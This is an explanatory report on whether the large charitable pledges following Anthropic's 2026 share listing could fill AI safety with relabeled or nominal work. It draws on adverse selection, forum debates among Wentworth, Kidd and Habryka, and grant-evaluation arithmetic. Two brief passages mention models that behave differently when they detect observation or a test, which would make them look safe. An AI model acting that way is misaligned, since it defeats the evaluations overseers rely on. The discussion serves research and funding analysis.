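# Relabeling of other work as AI safety when funding is abundant

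## The money entering AI safety and the kinds of relabeling

Relabeling means describing work as part of a cause to gain money or standing, without changing the work to serve that cause. It has become a concern in AI safety, the effort to lower the chance that artificial intelligence does serious harm, because people in the AI industry have pledged very large sums to charity and few people have the job of judging who should receive the money.

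Most of the new pledges come from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It sold its shares at $83 each. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* put the resulting valuation at around $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that could still be issued through options and similar rights.

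### The pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press story on KSL valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduced the founders' holdings from the share prospectus, which lists between 241 and 245 million shares each, or about 1.70 billion together. At the $83 offer price, 80% of those shares comes to $113 billion, close to the Associated Press figure. In March 2026, when the latest funding round had valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The estimated value of the same pledge roughly tripled in eight months.

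Anthropic is also committing 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, described the Fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which lets it make large gifts to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the stake could grow by two percentage points each time the valuation rises by more than half over the offer price, and the next threshold is about $124.50 a share.

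About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme, in which they pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every one pledged by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to honour pledges that employees made before 30 September. The company contributes Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this stock carries no vote and generally converts into ordinary shares when the holder sells to an outsider. A charity could therefore sell it for cash.

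The reports value these pledges at different share prices, so their totals cannot be added together directly. TechCrunch's $156 billion, for example, leaves out the founders and assumes a price of about $95. The table values all four pledges at the same three prices: the offer price, the first trade on 19 November, and the close on 20 November. The last two prices come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

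| Pledge | Shares (millions) | At $83.00 | At $111.50 | At $88.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,361 | $113bn | $152bn | $120bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 | $71bn | $95bn | $75bn |
| Company match | 550 | $46bn | $61bn | $49bn |
| Employees' own pledges | 242 | $20bn | $27bn | $21bn |
| Together | 3,003 | $249bn | $335bn | $265bn |

The employees' row is the least certain. It works backwards from TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion and assumes that estimate also used $95 a share. Some rows may overlap if founders have given through the matching programme. Still, the total of three billion shares is about 17% of the fully diluted count, which is close to Anthropic's own claim that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

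Anthropic is not the only source. Olson put the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

### How much of it might reach AI safety

Nobody can spend most of this money yet, and some of it may never arrive. The founders' pledge is a public statement of intent that they can revoke. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," the Associated Press reported. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, was more hopeful. He told Transformer that he expected the founders to follow through eventually, but said very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years.

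Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint reported that staff could sell 10% on the day of the listing and another 35% after the first quarterly results, and that most of them must then use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead. According to the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes just after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, which means mid-May at the latest. Even then, a donor may put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later, and US law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

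The larger uncertainty is what the money will fund. No donor is known to have reserved any share of these pledges for AI safety. The only sum with a stated purpose is $200 million for studying AI's impact on workers. UA.News described it as the Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment, while Olson and Business Standard reported that Anthropic had committed it before announcing the Fund. Anthropic told Olson that much of its public-benefit work, including its AI safety research, will continue inside the company, and that the Fund is meant for other kinds of giving. Charities for the global poor and for animals are preparing for gifts from the employees, and Transformer expected political campaigns to be another major beneficiary.

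TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, however, suggested that the money would probably go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to seek the most good per dollar and has long treated AI risk as a priority. A large flow of money into AI safety is therefore likely but not certain, and any estimate of its size is close to a guess.

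Few people could direct this much money. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, estimated in early 2026 that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. This is one insider's rough count, which depends on what "seriously" means, and funders may have hired since. But the mismatch would remain even if the count were well off. If donors gave AI safety just 1% of the $249 billion in a single year, about $2.5 billion, 60 evaluators would each have to place about $42 million on top of their existing work, and 30 would each have to place $83 million. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and was handling more than $140 million a year, or about $47 million each, and its members said they were already often short of time. Funders can move money faster by writing bigger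 cheques to organisations they know, so dollars per evaluator is only a crude measure of strain. It is most informative for applicants whom no funder knows, the kind a boom brings.

### What an evaluator has to judge

Evaluators of AI safety grants have to ask whether each proposed project would make AI less dangerous. AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, deliberate misuse, or systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One example is testing whether a model behaves differently when it has cues that someone is watching. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems more capable in general, for example through a training method that raises a model's scores in mathematics, programming and translation together. Many projects do some of both, and specialists dispute where the line falls.

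The first definition depends on a project's aim and the second on its effect, so a project can have a safety aim but a capabilities effect, or no effect at all. Nominal safety work is work that is labeled as safety but does little or nothing to reduce risks from AI, whatever its author intends.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

When the party offering money cannot observe quality, the offer attracts a disproportionate share of poor candidates. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof gave the standard account in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars, where only the owner knows whether the car is sound.

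In a simple version of his argument, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly across that range. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car would sell if everyone could see its quality. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer one price for all of them. At $2,000 every owner sells. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to the buyer, who has overpaid by $500. Buyers learn this and offer $1,500. The owners of the best quarter of the cars now keep them, so the average car still on sale is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to the buyer, who has overpaid again. In general, at a price *p* the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers. Buyers would therefore overpay at any price, and the market disappears even though they value every car more than its owner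 does.

The applicant pool in a grant round gets worse because of who joins it, whereas Akerlof's used-car market fails because the good cars leave. Good applicants mostly stay, since they want the money too. A group that does safety research anyway will apply whether the funder has $10 million or $100 million, but a bigger budget gives people outside the field more reason to apply. An application takes them about a week, and a one-in-twenty chance of $500,000 is worth $25,000 on average. In the short run, poor candidates can arrive faster than good ones, because training a new safety researcher takes years and rewriting the opening of an old proposal takes an afternoon.

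Funders who cannot judge strangers fund people they already know instead, so able newcomers may stop applying.

All of this depends on funders being unable to judge the quality of proposals. With enough skilled evaluators, many weak proposals would be little more than a nuisance, so the count of 30 to 60 people matters as much as the hundreds of billions. The restrictions on selling shares give funders some time to hire, but less than the full restriction period, because people can start reshaping their proposals as soon as they expect the money.

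Moral hazard begins after payment, when the funder cannot see, or cannot control, what a recipient does with the money. It differs from adverse selection, in which the funder doesn't know what an applicant is like or plans to do. The usual example of moral hazard is a driver with full theft insurance who may stop locking her car because the insurer now bears the loss and cannot watch her. She could have been careful when she bought the policy.

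### Four invented projects

People who worry about relabeling often have different things in mind. The four projects below are inventions, one for each.

**Pretence.** The founder of a failing customer-service chatbot company thinks talk of dangerous AI is silly. He reads the summaries of some successful safety grants, borrows their vocabulary and asks for $400,000 to build a "safety benchmark". He plans to spend most of it on his payroll while a contractor puts together a few hundred test questions. This is a clear case of adverse selection, because he decided to misuse the money before he applied, and he applied because he thought the funder could not tell. It resembles moral hazard only in that the misuse happens after he gets the money.

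One kind of relabeling changes only the introduction to a grant application. For example, a university group has spent six years shrinking neural networks to run on phones. This year its application opens with two paragraphs arguing that smaller networks are easier to inspect and therefore safer. The methods, experiments and planned papers match those in last year's application to a telecoms company. The professor half believes the new paragraphs, and the research may be excellent engineering. This is still adverse selection, because she knows how little has changed and an evaluator who sees only this year's application does not. The applicant pool can get worse without anyone lying. Companies can do something similar with products and results, which critics call safety-washing.

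**Drift.** Two researchers win a grant to find patterns inside a language model that tend to precede a false answer. They care about the problem and begin as planned. Eight months in, they notice that the same patterns help them pick better training data, and that models trained on this data write better code. That result brings them invitations and job offers, and by the end of the grant they spend nearly all their time on it. This isn't adverse selection, because the researchers were sincere when they applied. It is moral hazard if they knew the funder would object and relied on it not checking. If they told the funder and it agreed, it is ordinary research, which often changes direction. Any relabeling happens when they apply for a renewal and still call the work safety.

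**Honest disagreement.** A team proposes to train models to follow written instructions more exactly, and its proposal fully describes the likely commercial uses. One reviewer thinks the work will prevent accidents. Another thinks it will mostly give companies a better product and a reason to build more powerful systems sooner. Neither adverse selection nor moral hazard applies, since the team has concealed nothing and has done what it said it would. More information about the applicants would not settle the reviewers' disagreement, which is about how AI becomes dangerous.

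Only the chatbot founder and the professor are cases of adverse selection, which in theory should become more common when funding grows faster than funders' ability to judge proposals. Drift depends more on how closely funders follow the work after making a grant. Disagreement would exist even in a field with no money, although many new donors with varied opinions might fund more work that any given critic thinks useless. All four projects could appear under the same heading in a funder's public list of grants, with similar one-line descriptions. A critic counting the doubtful entries would include all four, so the total is only an upper limit on the number of cases of adverse selection.

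## The view that abundant money would fill the field with nominal safety work

People in effective altruism worried about applicants like the hypothetical chatbot founder years before Anthropic listed its shares. In early 2022, donors close to the movement, including the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were giving freely. That April, a newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum posted a warning titled *The Vultures Are Circling* under the name CitizenTen.

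### The vultures

CitizenTen described people telling one another online that they could win a grant by pretending to care about a cause, and had heard of chat groups for gaming the admission process. The sums were large enough to make this worthwhile. One fellowship offered a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions, and CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary. CitizenTen predicted that more and more applicants would learn what funders hoped to hear, and that more of them would get through no matter how good the interviews were.

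CitizenTen also argued against the obvious defences, saying that stricter criteria would make a bold funder cautious, tests of belief would make the community worse, and refusing young applicants would waste talent. The post included no alternative proposals.

CitizenTen's evidence was thin. When a reader asked how common the behaviour was, CitizenTen replied that it was not yet common at all and that the evidence was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". Sincere applicants still far outnumbered the others. The prediction was never properly tested, because FTX collapsed that November and much of the money was lost.

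In May 2026 another member of the forum revived the warning, after a forecast of new giving had spread through the movement. The forecast, in Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), was that donors would want to spend an extra $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Ransohoff started with about $370 billion in assets: $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. The low estimate assumes that donors spend 10% of that each year. The high estimate assumes that both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, which gives about $111 billion before she rounded it down. She valued the OpenAI stake well above the $130 billion in Olson's article. She also warned that actual spending could fall far short of what donors intend.

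Her range also covers every cause. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), for instance, cited it to support spending on vaccines for the world's poorest people. The forum poster nevertheless doubted the wisdom of advertising such sums. The poster thought that people who treated the work as just another job might turn out fine, but that the publicity could attract real scammers. The post gave no new evidence that this was happening.

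Neither post explained why impostors would do lasting harm. A funder loses what it pays them, but in a boom there is still money left for honest projects.

### From nominal projects to a nominal field

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the LessWrong forum as johnswentworth, argued in July 2023 that the harm would last. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He was commenting under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post about a shortage of money, where a reader had asked why so few people were lobbying for public funds. Wentworth answered that he would rather have no funding than public funding.

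Wentworth imagines a government that spends $100 billion on alignment without being able to tell good work from bad. He argues that the money would cause adverse selection by attracting people with useless projects labeled as alignment. Another commenter replied that this problem came from the size of the budget and the difficulty of the science, whoever paid, and that alignment in 2023 had fewer researchers than linguistics. The commenter accepted the mechanism and objected only that the field was still too small for it to be a worry.

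Wentworth guessed that nominal work would "quickly balloon to 90+% of the field". In a field with 100 useful projects and 25 nominal ones, the nominal ones would have to grow 36-fold, to 900, to make up 90% of the total, even if the number of useful projects stayed at 100. If the new money doubled the useful projects to 200, the nominal ones would have to reach 1,800. So the guess depends on more money producing little additional useful work, which is plausible while new researchers are still in training but much less plausible over a decade.

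The few available counts are far below 90%. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has long experience of evaluating grants, responded to *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Habryka argued that young people encouraged to found a safety organisation would by default end up selling the big AI companies "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments, which are practice tasks used to train models. Kidd replied that he knew of two such companies that had come out of AI safety, against roughly 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Kidd's count is informal, and as a founder in the field he has an interest in the answer.

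Some fields have also grown very large without stalling. One of Wentworth's critics pointed to machine learning, which he took to be mostly publicly funded and which still makes good progress, perhaps because its main conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies produced many of the field's biggest recent advances and because machine learning researchers can run a new method on a shared test and see whether the score goes up. The researcher Leo Gao, replying to a later post by Wentworth, argued more broadly that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. If he is right, a field could succeed even if 90% of it were useless.

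Wentworth's answer, in *The Median Researcher Problem* (2024), is that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, determine which ideas spread through a field. His example is a field where most researchers understand statistics poorly. The best ones see that a popular study is worthless, but they are few, and everyone else keeps citing it and teaching it to students. This argument makes the 90% figure less important than it first seems, because once more than half the field does nominal work, the median researcher does too.

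Wentworth offered little evidence for the claim and said he believed it mainly from watching how people treat research. His readers made several objections:

- Influence is very unequal. The heads of laboratories, and the people who publish in leading journals or supervise many students, count for far more than the median researcher does.
- Average researchers can often tell who is better than they are. A mediocre engineer copies a good one because the good one's machine works. This fails where a person needs the skill to do good research in order to recognise it.
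- Some average researchers already know the work is bad. One reader recalled a scientist who admitted that his field stood on shaky foundations and carried on because careers there depended on it.

The scientist in that last example lacked an incentive to change, and better training in statistics would not have given him one.

On this view, a funder who can't judge research asks the field's recognised experts, and in a field full of nominal work those experts have built their reputations on such work. They reward proposals that resemble their own and resist any standard that would expose them. Wentworth expected that people doing useful work would then have to "hack the funding system" to get paid, by describing good research in the terms of bad research, which is also relabeling. Hiring more reviewers would not help much at that point if they came from the same field.

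Academic mathematics is the best counterexample anyone raised. Governments pay for most of it, mathematicians judge one another's work, and the subject thrives. A commenter credited France's many secure, publicly funded posts for its record in the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. By his count, France has won 13 of the 66 medals, while the United States, with about five times the population, has won 15. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line. As another reader noted, an alignment paper can contain flawless mathematics and still have no connection to how real AI systems behave, and that connection is much harder to check than a proof.

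### Feedback and the cancer comparison

The argument therefore depends on whether anything outside the field can correct its mistakes. Wentworth thought cancer research had made steady progress despite much waste, because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works. Alignment has no equivalent test, so researchers may not learn whether a method controls a very powerful system until someone builds one.

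Some safety research gets quick feedback. The critic who brought up machine learning gave two examples, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and experiments on AI agents that learn from rewards. Reviewers can use this feedback to detect work that is about safety in name only. If the chatbot founder delivered his "safety benchmark", they could run it on a dozen models and check whether the scores predicted anything about how those models behave elsewhere.

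Wentworth accepted that such work can provide useful foundations. He objected that the problems most likely to kill people are those with poor feedback, because people don't particularly need research to stop problems they can see coming. That claim is too strong, since engineers can watch a bridge crack and still need research to prevent it. But he has a point about poor feedback. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, every ordinary test would make it look safe. A field that funded only measurable work could do that work well and still not address this problem.

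He also cited cancer research as evidence that money attracts waste. Based on a chart of trial success rates, he found it plausible that if cancer funding fell by a factor of ten, cancer trials would return to the success rate of trials for other diseases and patients would lose almost nothing.

The rates are lower for cancer, but not by enough to support this. The table gives the share of drugs entering Phase I, the first stage of human trials, that regulators eventually approved. The first row comes from BIO (2016), a report by the American biotechnology industry's trade association. In the second row, the overall rate comes from BIO (2021), and the split between cancer and other drugs comes from Statista's *Probability of success for oncology vs non-oncology drugs in the U.S*. The third row comes from Chancellor (2024), *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*.

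| Years | Source | Cancer drugs | Other drugs | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | BIO | – | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | Statista, BIO | 5.3% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | Chancellor | 4.7% | – | 6.7% |

At the 2011–2020 rate, regulators approve 53 of every 1,000 cancer drugs. To match the 9.3% success rate of other drugs without losing an approval, companies would have to drop about 430 of the failures, a cut of 43%. A tenfold cut would leave 100 drugs and 53 approvals, a success rate of 53%, while blood disorders, the best category in Chancellor's data, reached only 19.1%. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, which covered 24,448 drug programmes between 2005 and 2018, found a lower success rate for cancer drugs, 3.3%. Even that rate would imply a cut of about 65%. All of these calculations assume that companies could identify the failures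 in advance.

The excess failures of cancer drugs may not be waste. Scientific American's *The Cancer Industry* repeated a 2012 paper's claim that cancer trials fail more often than those in any other area. In Chancellor's newer data, respiratory drugs succeed slightly less often, at 4.5%, though asthma has had no political campaign like the war on cancer. Chancellor blamed part of the cancer failure rate on crowding, because many companies develop similar drugs and abandon those that would not sell. Immunotherapy for cancer, one of the most fashionable investments of the 2010s, had an approval rate of 12.4% in the BIO report for 2011–2020, well above the average for all drugs.

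The trial figures also don't cover the kind of funding Wentworth described. The Statista comparison includes only company-sponsored drugs, whereas his example was a politician's war on cancer, which mostly funded universities, hospitals and cancer centres. VQR's *Profits and False Promises* reports that US funding for cancer research rose from $500 million in 1972 to $6.5 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose about 6.5-fold over the same period, so funding roughly doubled in real terms.

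Cancer research is therefore poor evidence that abundant money fills a field with useless projects. It is still a fair illustration of what an outside check provides, because trials and regulators produce an approval rate, 5.3%, that anyone can debate. Nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for alignment.

### Ribbons on every tree

One of Wentworth's critics asked him to name a kind of research that would not have happened under public funding. Wentworth said this was the wrong question and told a story. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who wins his freedom by showing the farmer which tree his gold is buried under. The farmer has no shovel, so he ties a ribbon round the trunk and makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it. When he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. The leprechaun has kept his promise and the gold is still there, but the farmer never finds it.

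Wentworth argued that a field full of nominal work harms everyone who needs to find good research, even though that research may still get funded. Competent researchers have trouble finding one another, newcomers learn from people who do the work badly, and an outsider who consults a random expert usually gets bad advice. He conceded that a small amount of bad research does little damage.

His critic called this a cute story and asked for evidence. The critic thought it simpler to assume that more secure positions put more people on the problem, and that their success depends mostly on the subject and on who entered it first. Wentworth's best example was psychology before its replication crisis, in which many well-known findings failed when the studies were repeated. Good researchers can get around the ribbons by keeping track of people whose work has held up. A few hundred specialists can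 do this without any public ranking, but outsiders and newcomers can't, and a boom brings in many of both.

Kidd argued in a post that if outreach attracted many weak candidates, funders and training programmes could keep their standards high. Habryka replied that the people they turned away would take "an adversarial stance" because they would feel that the field owed them resources. He thinks applicants would deliberately mislead the people assessing them, which would make every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, organised groups would try to make the field's judgement worse so that they could get in.

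Habryka referred Kidd to his essay *Paranoia*, which starts from Akerlof's example of the used-car market. Defective cars are usually not much of a problem, Habryka writes, because a buyer can pay for an inspection. The problem becomes serious when the dealer also runs the inspection business, and then a second business that certifies the inspectors. In AI safety, the equivalents of an inspection might be references, earlier grants, places on training programmes and praise on forums. A rejected applicant could manipulate any of these, for example by starting a fellowship and certifying his friends, or by building a following and telling it that the reviewers are a clique.

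Habryka describes three ways people defend themselves, all of which hurt honest people. They can ignore a source of information, as he did with US public health advice during the COVID pandemic once he could no longer tell which of its scientists to trust. They can purge everyone they suspect, which also removes innocent people. Or they can act unpredictably, so that opponents can't tell what to target. A grantmaker who ignored every application from a stranger would be using the first defence.

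Kidd replied that MATS had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards, though he allowed that it might come with time. He and Habryka also disagree about whether the quality of MATS participants has risen or fallen. Habryka's main example doesn't quite fit his claim. He sees pressure at elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades, but he attributed it to people who were admitted and would not have been decades ago. This suggests that admitting weaker candidates changes an institution from within, which is closer to Wentworth's point about the median researcher than to pressure from rejected applicants. Rejected applicants have a motive to attack a field's judgement, but they usually have much less power to do so than insiders do.

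### Donors who understand the field

Wentworth aimed his argument at governments. He argued that politicians ultimately control public money, and that most of them know nothing about alignment and so either spend for political advantage or defer to the experts. He wrote in 2023 that private funders of alignment had mostly understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable, and could pick out useful work. He thought the incentives they created were flawed but far better than a government's.

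Many of the new donors build AI systems for a living, so they compare well with any legislature in knowledge of the field. But an engineer at Anthropic who suddenly has $20 million to give away still has a full-time job, which limits the time she can spend evaluating groups. If she asks colleagues which groups are reputable, she is deferring to the consensus just as the politician does, and the argument applies to her too. One commenter doubted that even professional funders did much better. He said, based on watching and talking to them, that they decided mostly on "superficial markers" and rarely went deep into technical detail.

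Private donors can also wait. A government agency often loses money it doesn't spend by the end of its budget period, which pushes it to fund something, but a private donor has no such deadline. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when a funder has too few people to investigate grants, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A reader doubted this and said he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. If the post is right, a shortage of evaluators delays grants more often than it leads to bad ones. Delay is harmful if the risk is urgent, but it doesn't fill the field with nominal safety work.

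Some private donors, such as FTX, choose not to wait. A commenter on the 2023 post about funding recalled that FTX had a lot of money and a low bar. He thought that it funded some projects it shouldn't have, but also gave first grants to some very good ones that earlier funders had passed over because the applicants had few connections or poor grant-writing skills. After FTX collapsed, other funders opened new rounds and applications overwhelmed them, which he attributed mainly to the growth FTX had encouraged. His account supports the first step of Wentworth's argument, that easy money attracts applicants, but it doesn't show that most of them were doing nominal work or that the field's standards fell.

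By December 2024, Wentworth had become much gloomier about the field that private donors had paid for. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he wrote that most researchers were working on easy problems instead of the ones that matter for survival, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Funders can see that Bob is making progress but can't easily see whether it matters, so over many grants the field fills up with researchers like him.

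If this is accurate, donors who understand AI offer much less protection than Wentworth supposed in 2023. His new explanation involves no politician, sudden flood of money or deception. But he assumed that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another reviewer found his description insightful.

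Whether Bob's work is nominal depends on whether debate between AI systems will help to control powerful ones, and competent researchers disagree about that.

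## The view that growth with selection is worth some dilution

Ryan Kidd thinks AI safety should grow quickly even if the average quality of its researchers falls. He argued this in *AI safety undervalues founders*, the November 2025 post that drew Habryka's warning about rejected applicants. He declared his conflict of interest as a founder and described the post as a lot of hot takes with less support than he would like.

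Kidd argues that newcomers need not be worse than the researchers already in the field, because most smart people work on something else and until recently universities hardly recognised AI safety as a subject. Outreach can therefore be broad as long as selection is strict later, in research grants and in programmes such as MATS and the machine learning engineering course ARENA. If weak posts crowd the forums, moderators can make them less visible. As a last resort, funders can slow the whole field by giving less. Even if the average researcher gets worse, Kidd expects the field to achieve more in total.

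He also thinks slow growth is harmful. He writes that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the number of researchers MATS put to work in the field grew by only 25% a year. Over three years at those rates, the companies would grow 8- to 27-fold and the number of researchers would roughly double. Kidd discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, the field would grow only about sixfold.

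Habryka replied that the companies' growth had been bad for the world and that AI safety isn't in a race to match it. Kidd agreed that the growth was bad but thought a shortage of safety researchers made it worse, because those researchers work to reduce the extra cost of building AI safely.

Some people think the field is short of good ideas rather than people. Kidd disagrees, and adds that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to fund more long shots, as venture capitalists do, since a few big successes can make up for many failures. One commenter pointed out that an investor can lose only the money she puts in, whereas an AI safety project can make the danger worse, with no obvious limit. Kidd thinks few safety start-ups could do that much damage, apart from any that became major AI developers or did toxic advocacy.

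### The 2022 memo

Kidd blames some of the field's caution on an influential 2022 memo, whose author he doesn't name. In his one-sentence summary, the memo opposed "mass movement building" because this would dilute the quality of the field. Dilution is a fall in the share of a field's people, papers or money that serves its original aim.

In 2025 Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand this concern. He had been more sympathetic in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, a post from May 2023 that called such worries "real and important". It listed three criticisms of programmes that recruit quickly: that they train more researchers than there are jobs for, that they add to the excitement about AI and train people who end up doing capabilities research, and that they fill the field with people who are naive or defer too much to others.

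*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post first drafted in December 2022, describes how even sincere people can weaken a field. Many people who run outreach have no expertise in AI and aim to get others to contribute, so they have little reason to check whether their arguments are sound. Some of their recruits come to believe that AI is dangerous without quite knowing why, or without having heard a strong counterargument.

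A commenter on Kidd's 2025 post compared the field's growth to "Eternal September". New users of the Usenet discussion boards used to arrive mainly each September, with the new university students. In the early 1990s they began arriving all year, and there were soon too many for the older users to teach them the customs. On this account, the field could safely reach the same size if it grew more slowly. The commenter added that strict selection at MATS comes too late to help a local discussion group, where promising people need good peers to learn from before they apply.

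Another commenter, also a professional field-builder, thought AI safety might have to accept a "trust penalty" and some schemers who try to get money and status. Investment banks and consulting firms attract plenty of applicants who will say whatever gets them hired, and seem to cope. But the commenter conceded that poor feedback in AI safety makes it harder to notice people who are only trying to look good.

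### A lower average and a larger total

Kidd could be right about the total even if his critics are right about the average. Suppose the hypothetical field from the discussion of Wentworth's 90% guess starts with 100 useful projects and 25 nominal ones. A boom then raises the number of useful proposals to 200 and nominal ones to 300, and reviewers approve 80% of the useful proposals and 20% of the nominal ones.

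| What funders do | Useful projects funded | Nominal projects funded | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom: fund all 125 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| After: fund all 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| After: fund all that pass review | 160 | 60 | 73% |
| After: fund 125 of those that pass | 91 | 34 | 73% |
| After: fund 125 at random | 50 | 75 | 40% |

If funders accept everything, the amount of useful work doubles, though its share of the total halves. If the 300 nominal projects harm nobody, their only cost is the $120 million spent on them, at $400,000 each. Review would save $96 million of that but also turn away 40 useful projects. A donor with far more money than good ideas to fund might reasonably prefer to fund every project.

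In the last two rows, funders can still handle only 125 grants, perhaps because they have too few people to set up and supervise more. The field then does less useful work than before the boom, even with fairly good reviewers. Growth helps only if funders can both judge proposals and make more grants.

The calculation also assumes that each useful project stays as valuable as it was before. Wentworth uses the story of the ribbons to argue that it wouldn't, because people would struggle to find the good research among the bad. Suppose the number of useful projects grows by a factor *g* and each keeps a fraction *f* of its value. Growth helps only if *g* × *f* is greater than 1. If the boom doubles the number of useful projects, each can lose almost half its value before the field is worse off. But if the boom adds only 20% more useful projects, a loss of 17% each is enough to cancel the gain.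 Nobody has measured *f*, so the two sides mostly argue from examples.

Some newcomers may do harm, too. One commenter helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The clearest case in which he changed someone's plans was a person who was uninterested in AI safety at first, decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job doing capabilities research at OpenAI. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading companies. He added that another 22% do safety work at for-profit companies, and acknowledged that critics might call some of that work safety-washing.

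The 2023 MATS post estimated that one more typical MATS researcher working on safety does enough good to outweigh the harm from 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, most of whom work on things like image generation. At that rate, losing 2% of researchers to capabilities work is trivial. But the estimate is a guess, and it is least convincing for the people critics worry about most, because a researcher who joins OpenAI to build its main models is not a typical capabilities researcher.

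### The cost of rejecting good applicants

A false negative is a suitable proposal that a funder rejects. Tyler John, a grantmaker at the Effective Institutions Project, wrote on X that funders were failing to make good grants because there were too few grantmakers. A former employee of Coefficient Giving recalled that it regularly rejected or delayed proposals that plausibly deserved money, mostly because it lacked the staff to evaluate them. Both accounts are insiders' impressions of proposals that they say nobody had time to examine properly. But they fit Hazell's report that after Coefficient Giving's team grew, its later grants were about as good as its earlier ones.

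Good applicants who were wrongly rejected are easy to overlook. A bad grant stays on a funder's public list, where critics can count it, but no public record shows that a funder rejected someone who then took a job elsewhere. A funder that worries about criticism therefore has a reason to reject too many people.

The share of nominal safety projects a funder can accept depends on how much good the useful ones do. Suppose a useful project costs $400,000 and does $2 million worth of good, while a nominal one costs the same and does none. A funder should then back any proposal with a better than one-in-five chance of being useful, and the programme could be worthwhile even if most of its grants failed. If each nominal project also did $400,000 worth of harm, the chance would have to be better than one in three. During a boom, the chance that any given proposal is useful falls as more people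 learn to write convincing ones.

All three defences that CitizenTen opposed in *The Vultures Are Circling* would produce false negatives. An example from MATS gives some support to the worry about turning away young applicants. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued under Kidd's post that people should usually gain experience in AI safety before they found an organisation. Kidd answered that Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first asked him to be a mentor, and has since become one of the field's most influential mentors and researchers. A rule based on publications could have excluded Nanda, although he is one success picked in hindsight, and mentoring carries less risk than running an organisation.

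Tests of belief could admit the hypothetical chatbot founder and reject an honest researcher who has doubts about AI risk. One MATS mentor said he was not very convinced that technical researchers should be picked for their concern about catastrophe, and would rather look for people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Habryka said he felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the risk. They disagree partly about what the field needs, which better interviews wouldn't settle.

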